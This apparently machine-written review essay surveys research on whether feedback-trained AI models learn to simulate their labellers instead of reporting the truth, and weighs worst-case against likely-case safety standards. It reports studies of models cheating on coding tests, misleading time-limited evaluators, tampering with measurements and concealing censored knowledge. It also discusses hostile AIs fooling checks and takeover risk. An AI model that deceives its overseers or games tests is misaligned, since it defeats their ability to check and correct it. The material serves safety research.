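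More recently, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model that has learned good rules keeps them when the reward changes. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, to follow a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. The constitution also included a preference for certain cheeses, which made it easy to check whether the model had absorbed the document. After this character training, they applied reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules.

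One experiment rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised as maths problems. The model without character training gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of these requests at first and 82% after 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and they roughly matched the ordinary model by 120 steps. The constitution's rule against harm doesn't seem to explain even this delay, because training on a constitution without that rule slowed the change about as much.

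The character-trained models did reason differently. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a home-made knife was only a small weapon. The ordinary model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. Because these percentages cover only harmful answers, they don't show that character training made such answers more common.

The other experiment used coding environments in which the model could cheat. Khursheed and colleagues tested the trained models on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by cheating. On one such set, the ordinary model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% after training. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, and rewarding them for following the constitution during the same training didn't reduce the cheating. On another set of tasks, automatic monitors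 caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of the ordinary model's.

A network could learn all of this without modelling the grader, for example by learning to answer whatever looks like a maths problem. The training was also artificial, as Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge. Every coding environment allowed cheating, half of each batch in the other experiment contained the disguise, and they used only one small model.

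The experiment is more informative about whether a policy learned first will last. Character training slowed the models' learning of harmful answers but didn't stop it, and it didn't prevent cheating on the coding tasks. So an early habit of honesty didn't fully protect these models against later mistakes in their feedback. The effects of character training lasted better where the new reward didn't directly oppose them. On simple writing tasks with a loophole in the marking, which were unlike the coding environments, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the ordinary model.

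## Base rates: honest answers to questions the labellers could not check

A model that copies its grader's preferred style of quotation marks may still answer factual questions honestly. To find out whether training has produced a human simulator, researchers must ask the model about cases that its labellers would get wrong but that the researchers can answer correctly. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, engineers label code as correct or faulty and never make a mistake. The trained model then receives code whose faults are too subtle for the engineers to notice. It can report the faults or call the code correct, as the engineers would.

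Nobody can run this test on questions that are beyond everyone, because there would be nothing to mark the answers against. Researchers therefore handicap the supervisor. They let a small model write the labels, give people only a few minutes to judge, or plant a mistake, and they keep the right answers for the final test. A common way to report the result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

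The student is the model trained on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the same model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, then the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A perfect copy of the supervisor would recover nothing. PGR isn't the share of questions that a model answered honestly, because on a yes/no question, a student that makes its own mistake where the supervisor is wrong gives the same answer as one that copied the supervisor.

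### When every training label is correct

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. A list called the vault holds a diamond, a "protector" and a "robber" each run commands, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In the trusted examples, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted ones, the robber may take the diamond, leaving a rock of equal hardness behind, with altered code reporting the right shine. Of the untrusted training examples, 40% kept the diamond and passed all three measurements, and 10% passed them without it. A classifier that predicted a diamond whenever all three measurements passed would therefore be wrong about a fifth of those vaults.

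The techniques tested beat simple baselines on most of the benchmark's four datasets, but did worse than training on the true labels. The researchers wrote the tampering by hand, so the benchmark can measure how well a technique detects tampering but not how often a model would learn to tamper.

Later that year, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained the mistakes into the model itself. They finetuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob".

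The probe corresponds to the ELK reporter. On Alice's questions, the true answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to read either. If it learned to read the model's answer, it would repeat Bob's errors. Mallen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best kind of probe mostly tracked the truth and recovered 75% of the gap, which on average corresponds to a rise from 0.53 to about 0.79. Probes on the middle layers generalized more predictably than probes on later layers.

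This is good evidence that a network can still represent the truth while giving a false answer. It is weaker evidence about what a more powerful reporter would learn, because a linear probe can only read out what the network has already computed, so it has little capacity to model a labeller.

*The Geometry of Truth*, by Marks and Tegmark, reported directions in a model's activity that separate true statements from false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with classifiers given only the wording of a statement. These classifiers do little better than guessing on most of the datasets, and the probes generally carry over to new datasets better than they do. But a probe can outperform a wording-only classifier and still be unreliable. A probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another correctly classified only 7% of statements that one number is smaller than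 another, while the wording-only classifier got all of them wrong. A probe on a bigger model classified 55% correctly. The 7% score suggests that the first probe had learned something like "the bigger number comes first", which fits every training label but gives the wrong answer on the new statements.

A useful probe also has to distinguish what is true from what some group of people believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe for what people of an earlier era believed was almost at right angles to the probe for truth, so a statement's score on one gives little information about its score on the other. This is encouraging because it means a model can represent the two separately. But the paper lists as a limitation that the truth probe may be tracking how likely or coherent a statement sounds rather than what the model believes.

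### When the labels contain the supervisor's mistakes

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studies what happens when the labels are partly wrong. The team trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and finetuned a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included.

The student nearly always did better than its supervisor. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but could recover over 40% when the two models were closer in size. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and rarely more than 20%.

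These students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, but not all of them. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have learned some of its errors. Longer training could make this worse. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the first pass through the training data was complete. Stopping at the best moment would have improved recovery on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires knowing the right answers. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data the student would imitate its supervisor perfectly. The Bayesian calculation for predictable errors supports this expectation. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical analysis, also concludes that a strong model should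 avoid excessive training on weak labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though training pushed all of them to copy. Some of this may be because larger models make fewer mistakes of their own. Burns and colleagues also reduced copying by adding a loss term that rewards a student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term didn't help in every setting, and in some it made results worse.

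Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the truth. A false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator accepts.

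| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

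Training barely improved the correctness of the outputs. The models learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one of the reading experiments, evaluators were wrong more than half the time on two-choice questions.

Nobody designed these rewards to encourage deception, so the result shows that ordinary feedback training can exploit evaluators' weaknesses. It doesn't show that the models were human simulators. They had only about seven billion parameters, and the researchers did not establish whether they knew the right answers. A model that argues persuasively for an answer it believes would produce the same figures. The evaluators also worked under time limits, which made them weaker than a company's evaluators could be.

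### Taking the labeller out of training

If models learn their labellers' mistakes, one remedy is to train without labellers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another, where the model can easily predict each label from the others. The hope is that these labels express a concept the model already has, such as truth.

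The researchers tested this on a task where models are much better than people, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five human annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs. The model reached about 80% with its own labels, the same as with correct ones. Prompting it with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability. The method also matched correct labels on arithmetic solutions and common misconceptions. It did no better than guessing when they secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, since no model would naturally interpret "good" that way.

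The poems show a weakness of the method, which finds whatever concept is most prominent in the model. On some questions, that could be what people believe. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with datasets in which another concept was more prominent than truth. The paper compared unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on simple questions with reliable labels in the hope that the result carries over to difficult ones. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger.

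In one test, the models had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two candidates. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the candidates, chosen at random. Most lost less than 5 points when one candidate had extra punctuation, and less than 2 after a change of tense. The methods seem to have been less robust to the character's opinion than to the other changes, although it was unrelated to the right answer.

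A test on political statements gave a clearer result. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political stance, and the two were unrelated. Although no label had rewarded attention to politics, every method's answers matched stance better than accuracy when the prompt asked about stance. When the prompt asked about accuracy, every method except one group of combined probes still did.

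Easy-to-hard generalization did better on security, where the task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. No unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Although the easy-to-hard probe was trained only on comparisons of numbers, it reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters. On a model with 8 billion, it reached only 0.67. Combining the two approaches helped in some cases but did not solve the problem.

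Canavan and colleagues left out methods that finetune the whole model, and they used base models that had to answer without reasoning first. Some of their datasets are also artificial. Still, they make the important point that the earlier successes came on standard benchmarks, which rarely contain a tempting alternative to truth. If a method follows the wrong concept on questions that nobody can check, the failure may go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar problem with choosing the easy tasks. Training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests may not make it honest if the tests don't reliably measure honesty.

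### Telling the model who is judging

Another approach keeps the flawed evaluator but describes it to the model in each training prompt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and cites the human simulator as part of its motivation. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training. If the model has learned to answer as the described evaluator would like, it should now answer as an ideal evaluator would like.

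In the main test of honesty, a model sees a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and must say whether the answer is correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earns 1, and approving it earns s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represents how much the evaluator likes agreement. Approving a right answer always earns at least 1. After training, the prompt describes an evaluator with s = 0.

If every value of s is equally common, s averages 1, so a model that can't see s earns as much by agreeing with everyone as by being honest, at least before some technical adjustments to the reward. This is close to the case of two equally scored policies. The untrained model wrongly agreed with users at a rate of 47.4%. Training without the description hardly changed this, with models ending at 47.9% on average. Models that could read the description ended at 21.6%, and giving descriptions at random brought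 no improvement.

The nine training runs behind that average varied widely. In six, the model learned to respond to the description, while in three it remained as agreeable as before. The task is also easier than the SmartVault's because about half of the evaluators in training had s below 1, so the models had often received more reward for honesty and only had to extend a pattern they had already seen. A real labeller can't describe blind spots that nobody knows about. In the other experiment, which used politically slanted articles, describing the slant raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the original model had scored 82.0% before training on them.

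### Knowledge that models withhold

Some researchers begin with a model that already conceals what it knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), models learned to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A planted secret may be unusually easy to find, so *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied falsehoods that came from developers' own training. Qwen3 models, from a Chinese developer, often make false claims about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen Square protests. They sometimes answer correctly, so they must know at least some of the facts.

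The researchers wrote 960 questions with the help of another model, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of them for the test. The rate of false answers on these questions is therefore not a base rate for anything. What the test measures is how well different techniques recover the truth. Three worked most reliably:

- removing the chat format and letting the model continue a document that contrasts a censored AI with an unbiased one
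- showing the model 16 of its own truthful answers to unrelated questions
- finetuning it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects

No technique eliminated the false answers. But when the researchers asked the censored model to judge its own replies, it spotted falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model.

The document technique is especially relevant to the human simulator. The model often wrote the falsehood alongside the truth, but presented it as what a censored AI would say. It could evidently produce both the true answer and the approved one, and the context affected which one it gave. The comparison is limited because developers had trained the model specifically on these topics and many people know the right answers. The approved answer is also not necessarily what the censor believes.

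Honesty training doesn't always carry over to new subjects, and *Spilling the Beans* (2025) gives a possible reason. The paper describes finetuning models to admit their factual mistakes, in the hope that they will also admit to hidden objectives. This generalized well when the models confessed to mistakes they would naturally make, and much less when the mistakes had been placed in the conversation. The researchers also tried hard questions that a model consistently got wrong. Most of the generalization disappeared when the confessions matched the truth, but much of it returned when they matched what the model believed.

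This complicates the advice to collect more accurate labels. When a model is mistaken, a correct label rewards it for saying something it doesn't believe, so to the model the label looks much like an evaluator's error. Truthful labels may therefore teach honesty only on questions where the model already knows the truth.

### Planted mistakes and real ones

In some ways a planted mistake is easier to learn than a real one. Bob's rule for addition takes one sentence to state and never varies, and his name marks when it applies. Real labellers also make random slips, which a simulator can't predict.

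The number of mistakes is a poor guide to how learnable they are. In the blog experiment, the annotators' labels for the training pairs were right only 53.8% of the time. Labels that poor could come from random guessing or from applying the same stereotype every time, and a simulator could learn only the stereotype. In a related result, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a simple class of learners that the value of a weak supervisor depends on which of its errors the student inherits, and that nobody can work this out from unlabelled data alone. A limited number of correct labels can supply the missing information, but people lack correct labels when a theft is hidden.

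In other ways, real human mistakes are easier to learn than a small language model's, because pretraining data contains a great deal about what people believe and very little about how small models err. Burns and colleagues call this a weakness of their set-up and warn that it may be harder to stop future models from imitating humans. In early experiments, they also found that students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. Their main results may therefore be too optimistic about human supervision.

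Methods that catch planted mistakes may miss real ones. In the RLHF experiments, Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had detected planted flaws in code with an AUROC of 99.3%, but it did no better than chance on their own models' misleading outputs. Casademunt and colleagues, by contrast, found that probes trained on unrelated statements worked well on censored models. One possible explanation is that the censored models encoded the truth, while the small models that misled their evaluators may have encoded their wrong answers as true, leaving no correct answer for a probe to recover.

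None of these experiments measures how often ordinary training produces human simulators. Mallen and colleagues trained their models to make Bob's errors, and Burns and colleagues trained student models on labels that were often wrong. The experiment with political statements comes closest to a failure that nobody prompted, because the methods followed stance even though no label favoured it. But those methods read an existing concept out of a base model, and stance is not the same as a labeller's belief.

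A more direct test would choose a subject on which labellers share a misconception and finetune a capable model only on questions the labellers answer correctly. Researchers would first check that the model had learned the right answer, then ask about the misconception and count how often the model repeated the labellers' view. Even this would probably be easier than the SmartVault, because if researchers know the right answer, somebody has probably written it down, and the model's training text may include it along with the misconception. When an AI system discovers something that no person knows, its training text will contain only what people believe.

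## Choosing a standard: when a possible failure should count and when an observed frequency is enough

Nobody has measured how often ordinary training produces a human simulator, and nobody could measure it on questions that no one can answer. A developer who wants to use human feedback has to decide how to proceed without that measurement. The developer can apply a worst-case standard and assume that training produced a human simulator until someone shows otherwise, or use likely-case reasoning and estimate the chance from the available evidence.

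### Reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris, who helped propose the behavioural selection model, has listed several reasons for assuming the worst. He thinks people often confuse these reasons, and admits he had recently done so himself.

Sometimes an opponent is looking for your mistakes. Suppose ten clever people check a hostile AI's plans for hidden traps. Only a tiny share of possible plans is dangerous, but that doesn't help them, because the AI is searching for exactly those plans. If they block some of its options, it will use the others. In such cases, Shlegeris thinks people should look for a system that they can strongly argue is infallible.

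Another possibility is that most of the available options are bad, even though nobody is selecting for bad ones. Some researchers say this is true of training because it can reach more deceptive policies than honest ones. Shlegeris points out that gradient descent isn't optimizing for harm, so if half the policies it might find were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one. How common bad policies are therefore matters much more than whether any exist.

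The SmartVault involves both situations. Gradient descent selects the reporter, but not for its ability to deceive people. The vault's search then selects a plan that looks good to the people checking it. If the reporter is a human simulator, a strong search will probably find a plan that fools it, however rare such plans are. For example, if there is a 10% chance that training produces the simulator and a 90% chance that the search then finds a fooling plan, the chance of a hidden theft is 9%. Evidence about training could lower the first probability, but the second should be assessed with worst-case reasoning.

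The boundary between the two situations isn't sharp, because optimization can find weak points even without an adversary. In linear programming, a standard method for problems such as scheduling a factory, the best solution almost always lies at a corner of the permitted region. Training that rewards approval similarly tends to find the graders' mistakes, so any estimate of the probability of a feedback-modelling policy has to allow for this pressure.

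Many small risks can also add up to a large one. Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join a team of labellers and corrupt the data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred other scenarios just as plausible. If a project can fail in 100 independent ways and each has a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 63%. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the measurement-tampering benchmark, suggested the more general reason that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

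The remaining reasons don't imply that anything will go wrong. A researcher may adopt pessimistic assumptions because a method that works under them will also work in easier conditions, or may study bad scenarios because extra effort does the most good there. Suppose a given amount of alignment work always lowers the log-odds of a catastrophe by the same small amount. The fall in its probability p is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work reduces the probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. If the work is equally difficult and equally neglected in each kind of world, people who think the overall risk is low should therefore prepare for worlds that are worse than they expect, and people who think it is high should prepare for better ones.

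Anyone who calls a failure story far-fetched needs to know which of these reasons lies behind it.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Does it predict failure? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent is looking for your mistakes | Yes | No dangerous option exists, or the opponent can't find one |
| Most options are bad | Yes | Evidence that good options are common |
| Many small risks add up | Yes, taken together | Evidence that the risks are fewer or smaller |
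| People are too optimistic | Yes, in general | A good record of forecasts about similar projects |
| Pessimistic assumptions give general solutions | No | The assumptions make the problem impossible |
| Effort does the most good in bad scenarios | No | The same effort would do more good elsewhere |

The objection that neural networks don't reason with Bayes nets is a good reply to someone who predicts that they will, but not to a researcher who chose the Bayes net because it is easy to analyse.

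### Why ARC works on the worst case

ARC reasons about the worst case partly because it wants a method that works however neural networks turn out, and partly for convenience. Christiano and colleagues say they can examine many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. They can also study problems that today's models are too weak to exhibit. In *My research methodology*, Christiano adds that it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice.

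A commenter doubted that this makes the task easier, because a method has to survive every plausible story, which seems to require understanding its behaviour anyway, and a solution to a toy case may fail on a real one. Christiano replied that current methods still fail on the toy cases, so researchers can make fast progress for some time before they reach that difficulty. He accepted that how close they would then be to a working method is an open question.

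ARC also has a reason based on trouble it expects. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works for human-level AI will break down soon afterwards, before anyone can develop another. This could happen to any method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people. They also worry that researchers may get no clear warning until the danger is close.

Christiano's more recent estimates show that someone can work on the worst case without thinking it the most likely one. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan for that situation, but gives it only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that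 ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of a takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, and a little into fundamentally new methods.

Christiano uses likely-case reasoning to decide how much worst-case research is worth doing. His view of the warning signs also seems to have changed. He now thinks nothing conceptually surprising has to happen to get from a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face for reward to one that would try to take over a government. People may therefore see the failures coming, but he doubts this will show anyone how to fix them. If existing methods break down, he expects developers to be able to delay for months or years, not decades.

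### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers also design for the worst case. When they invented public-key cryptography, they asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message. They didn't think this was the usual situation, but the assumption was simple, and a method that worked under it would also work when nobody was listening.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano uses the history of cryptography to defend vague failure stories. He says that early cryptographers more or less told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories only gradually turned into precise definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents. He thinks alignment may be at that earlier stage. However, cryptography now has precise definitions,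 while alignment researchers still can't say exactly what an AI must be unable to do.

The comparison made Wei Dai more pessimistic about alignment, and he asked Christiano why it hadn't had the same effect on him. Christiano answered that it is usually easy for a theorist to describe attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and that developers often leave such gaps because they don't care enough about security. His example was SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers. He guessed that someone already knew of a material weakness in its security proof, or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort. If he is right, even a system with a security proof is protected only against the attacks the proof covers, and most of the others are foreseeable.

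He also thought the two fields might differ in an important way, because AI developers have some influence over whether training produces an adversary, while cryptographers can't prevent eavesdroppers from existing. It therefore makes sense for developers to ask how likely training is to produce one. Once they have an adversary, their position is much more like the cryptographer's.

### Objections to the standard

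#### The stories involve unrealistic models

ARC's stories feature models that simulate physics atom by atom or reason with a single Bayes net, and real networks do neither. Christiano agrees that real networks will be more complicated, but he expects capable ones to do things that resemble logical deduction, updating on evidence and modelling physics at some level. He has seen no alignment method that works because a model is complicated. People are more likely to understand some part of a bigger, messier model but less likely to understand every part. But he rejects stories in which the model is too weak to use language or to understand roughly what people want.

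This is a good reply in defense of a method meant to work for any model, but it is less persuasive against a developer who relies on facts about real networks. If pretrained models reliably keep concepts such as "diamond", the developer needn't worry about a predictor that has discarded them, but would need evidence that much stronger models keep them too.

#### "Plausible" has no fixed meaning

Rohin Shah, who liked the general approach, described a story that seems to defeat every method. The designers overlook some circumstance, and the model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they overlooked. He couldn't see exactly why this story was less acceptable than Christiano's. Christiano said he starts from stories like this but then tries to explain why the rule would lead the model to kill someone. He adds detail a limited number of times before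 he accepts that a story is plausible, and he agreed that this takes judgment. Shah concluded that he couldn't yet apply the method himself.

Under this standard, two careful people could disagree about whether a method had failed. That may not matter much within a small research group, whose members can learn to judge stories in similar ways, but it would matter a lot if a regulator adopted the standard.

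#### Researchers add assumptions too slowly

Christiano allows players to exclude a story by explicitly assuming something about the world. Another commenter under *My research methodology* thought the field was far too reluctant to do this, partly because machine learning researchers like to assume nothing about the function they are trying to approximate. He had designed an agent with three safety interlocks, which limit its capabilities in specific ways to make it easier for people to oversee. He accepted that one can always construct an unlikely story in which such an agent is unsafe, but proposed assuming that the relevant prediction error is very improbable and supporting that assumption with simulations and experiments.

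This seems a reasonable way to engineer a system, but it gives up the worst-case standard. An assumption that a risk is low is a claim about frequency, and it needs the same kind of evidence as any other such claim. Its advantage is that everyone can see which number the system's safety depends on.

#### A method can be good enough without surviving every story

Christiano recalls that a colleague at OpenAI worried less than he did about the same problems, partly because the colleague only wanted something good enough to work in practice. One commenter similarly argued that most possible bridge designs would fall down, but you could still reliably make money by betting that new bridges will stay up. Another replied that this depends on someone knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody has the equivalent knowledge about AI. The bridge comparison therefore supports the likely-case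 view only to the extent that developers' record with current models carries over to later ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two hopes held by people who expect alignment to work out in practice. Neither requires a method that works in every conceivable scenario. The first is that ELK will turn out to be easy, perhaps because models trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly. The second is that developers can get by with weaker systems, whose work people can check piece by piece, until those systems help find a better solution.

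A worst-case standard can also be impossible to meet. If the world may follow any pattern, no learning method can guarantee accurate predictions. Some goals remain achievable, such as doing nearly as well over time as the best of several fixed strategies. It is still unknown whether avoiding deliberate harm is one of them.

Some standards fall between the worst case and the likely case. Engineers who run large websites often track the slowest 1% of responses, because the average hides serious problems and the single worst response may be a fluke. A developer could similarly require good behaviour in 99.9% of plausible situations, but would need to know how often each situation will arise.

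### What a run without failures can show

Suppose researchers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, about 3/n when n is large.

If the reward-tampering experiment had produced no failures in its 33,000 trials, the bound would have been about 1 in 11,000, which would still allow some 90,000 failures in a billion uses. Researchers would need about three billion trials without a failure to bring the bound below one in a billion. The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate could be zero, but the trials alone couldn't establish that.

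All 33,000 trials would concern one model. If the question is whether a training method produces human simulators, each trial has to be a separately trained model, and thousands of answers from the same model count as one trial. Suppose a laboratory trains 20 models from different random starting points and somehow establishes that all of them are good. Setting (1 − p)²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 14% on the chance that the next one is bad. The distinction matters because separate training runs can end very differently, as they did in the experiment where the model was given a description of the evaluator.

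How low the bound needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a good model brings a benefit B and a bad one does harm H. If the only alternative is to do nothing, using the method pays off on average when

p < B / (B + H)

The table shows how many good models in a row would be enough to bring the 95% bound down to that level.

| Harm of a bad model compared with benefit of a good one | Highest acceptable chance of a bad model | Good models needed |
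|---|---|---|
| 4 times as large | 20% | 14 |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 299 |
| 9,999 times as large | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A developer could collect this evidence for a small model that does modest harm when it fails, but nobody could train a frontier model 30,000 times to get it. For very large harms, developers need other evidence, such as an understanding of why training produces one policy and not the other.

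#### Why the bounds don't carry over

Both bounds apply only to the kind of case researchers sampled, and more capable models may behave differently. For instance, grader-following rose over o3's training, so a bound based on an early checkpoint could have been too low for a later one. A weak model may also be safe only because it can't predict its labellers well enough to simulate them.

Changing the feedback creates a similar problem. New graders make different mistakes, and a model may learn to exploit these even if it never learned to exploit the old ones. Even the 20 separately trained models would probably be trained on the same labels, so if those labels contained a learnable error, all 20 might copy it. The 14% bound accounts for random variation between training runs but not for a different set of labels.

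The choice of test questions matters too. A human simulator passes every test that its labellers can mark correctly, so a developer could run a million such tests and learn nothing about hidden tampering. Deployment can also make rare failures common. Suppose one plan in 11,000 would fool the people who check it, and the SmartVault considers 10,000 plans chosen independently. There is about a 60% chance that at least one of those plans would fool people. If such a plan looks better than the rest, the SmartVault will choose it.

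Measurements from several generations of models are more useful than measurements from one because they may reveal a trend. If capabilities grow steadily, there should be many failures that are worse than a leak of private data but less severe than a catastrophe, and developers can learn from them which safety methods keep working as models improve. This is a good argument about failures that people notice, but it is less reassuring about a human simulator, whose failures become harder to notice as the system's actions become harder to follow.

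In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano traces the difficulty to nobody understanding why a neural network works, and therefore not knowing which changes in its inputs will make it stop working. A model that told the truth only when it believed it was in training could have a perfect record until its release. ARC hopes that explaining why the model performs well in training would reveal this condition before release.

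The Alignment Research Center has built much of its recent agenda around what it calls the Matching Sampling Principle. Christiano describes a related conjecture that, as researchers spend more computation, estimates based on a network's structure should improve faster than the best estimates from experiments. If that held for behaviour under new conditions, it would offer a way past the limits of counting failures. But the plan also assumes that explaining what a network has learned isn't much harder than training it, and he puts the chance of that at less than 50%.

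### Three uses of a counterexample

People can use a counterexample to guide research, decide what to measure, or justify forbidding a deployment. Each use needs a different amount of evidence because a false alarm does more harm in some cases than in others.

A plausible story about how a policy could fail is enough to justify research, because if the story turns out to be wrong, a few people will have wasted some time. Christiano uses counterexamples this way, and Turner accepts this use as a first step. Christiano also recommends pursuing theory and experiments in parallel, because he sees perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming. Belrose and Pope would put much less effort into a story about scheming, since they consider spontaneous scheming very improbable.

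Researchers can also use a counterexample to decide what to measure. Christiano and colleagues say that even if they never find a worst-case solution, people will know what to watch for if they know where the best strategies could break down. Christiano expects any workable method to depend on quantities that only experiments can supply. For example, it matters a great deal whether training an aligned model costs 1.01 times as much as training an ordinary one or 101 times as much. People who disagree about the worst-case standard can still agree to use counterexamples this way. A critic who thinks a human simulator is unlikely can predict a low rate of simulated answers, and an experiment could prove the critic wrong.

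Forbidding a deployment takes more evidence than the possibility of a bad policy, and how much more depends on Shlegeris's distinction. If the counterexample describes how an already hostile AI could get past a safeguard, its rarity is not very reassuring, and it may be reason enough not to rely on that safeguard. If it describes a policy that training might find, the developer should ask how often training finds it.

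Yudkowsky's security mindset comes closest to treating an unanswered counterexample as decisive, at least for very powerful systems. It requires developers to have a positive argument that the system is safe, and a record without failures isn't one. Turner, Belrose and Pope want evidence about what training produces, so none of them would treat the mere possibility of a bad policy as decisive.

Christiano's position is less strict than his research method might suggest. Dai asked him what he would want before letting an algorithm become potentially superintelligent. Christiano said he would want a lot of work before deploying one anywhere a failure would be catastrophic. He would try to prove whatever properties can be proved, and show how the system could fail if key claims were wrong. He would also test it on hostile inputs, and retrain it under conditions that seemed as bad as possible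 without invalidating the safety argument. He doesn't expect this work to produce a complete proof of safety. At best, he expects some convincing arguments and several years in which people have tried and failed to find a plausible story of failure.

Refusing to deploy is also risky if other developers go ahead, so ARC wants a solution that costs little more than the unsafe alternative. One careful company may hold back because of a counterexample, but its competitors would still have nothing safer to use.
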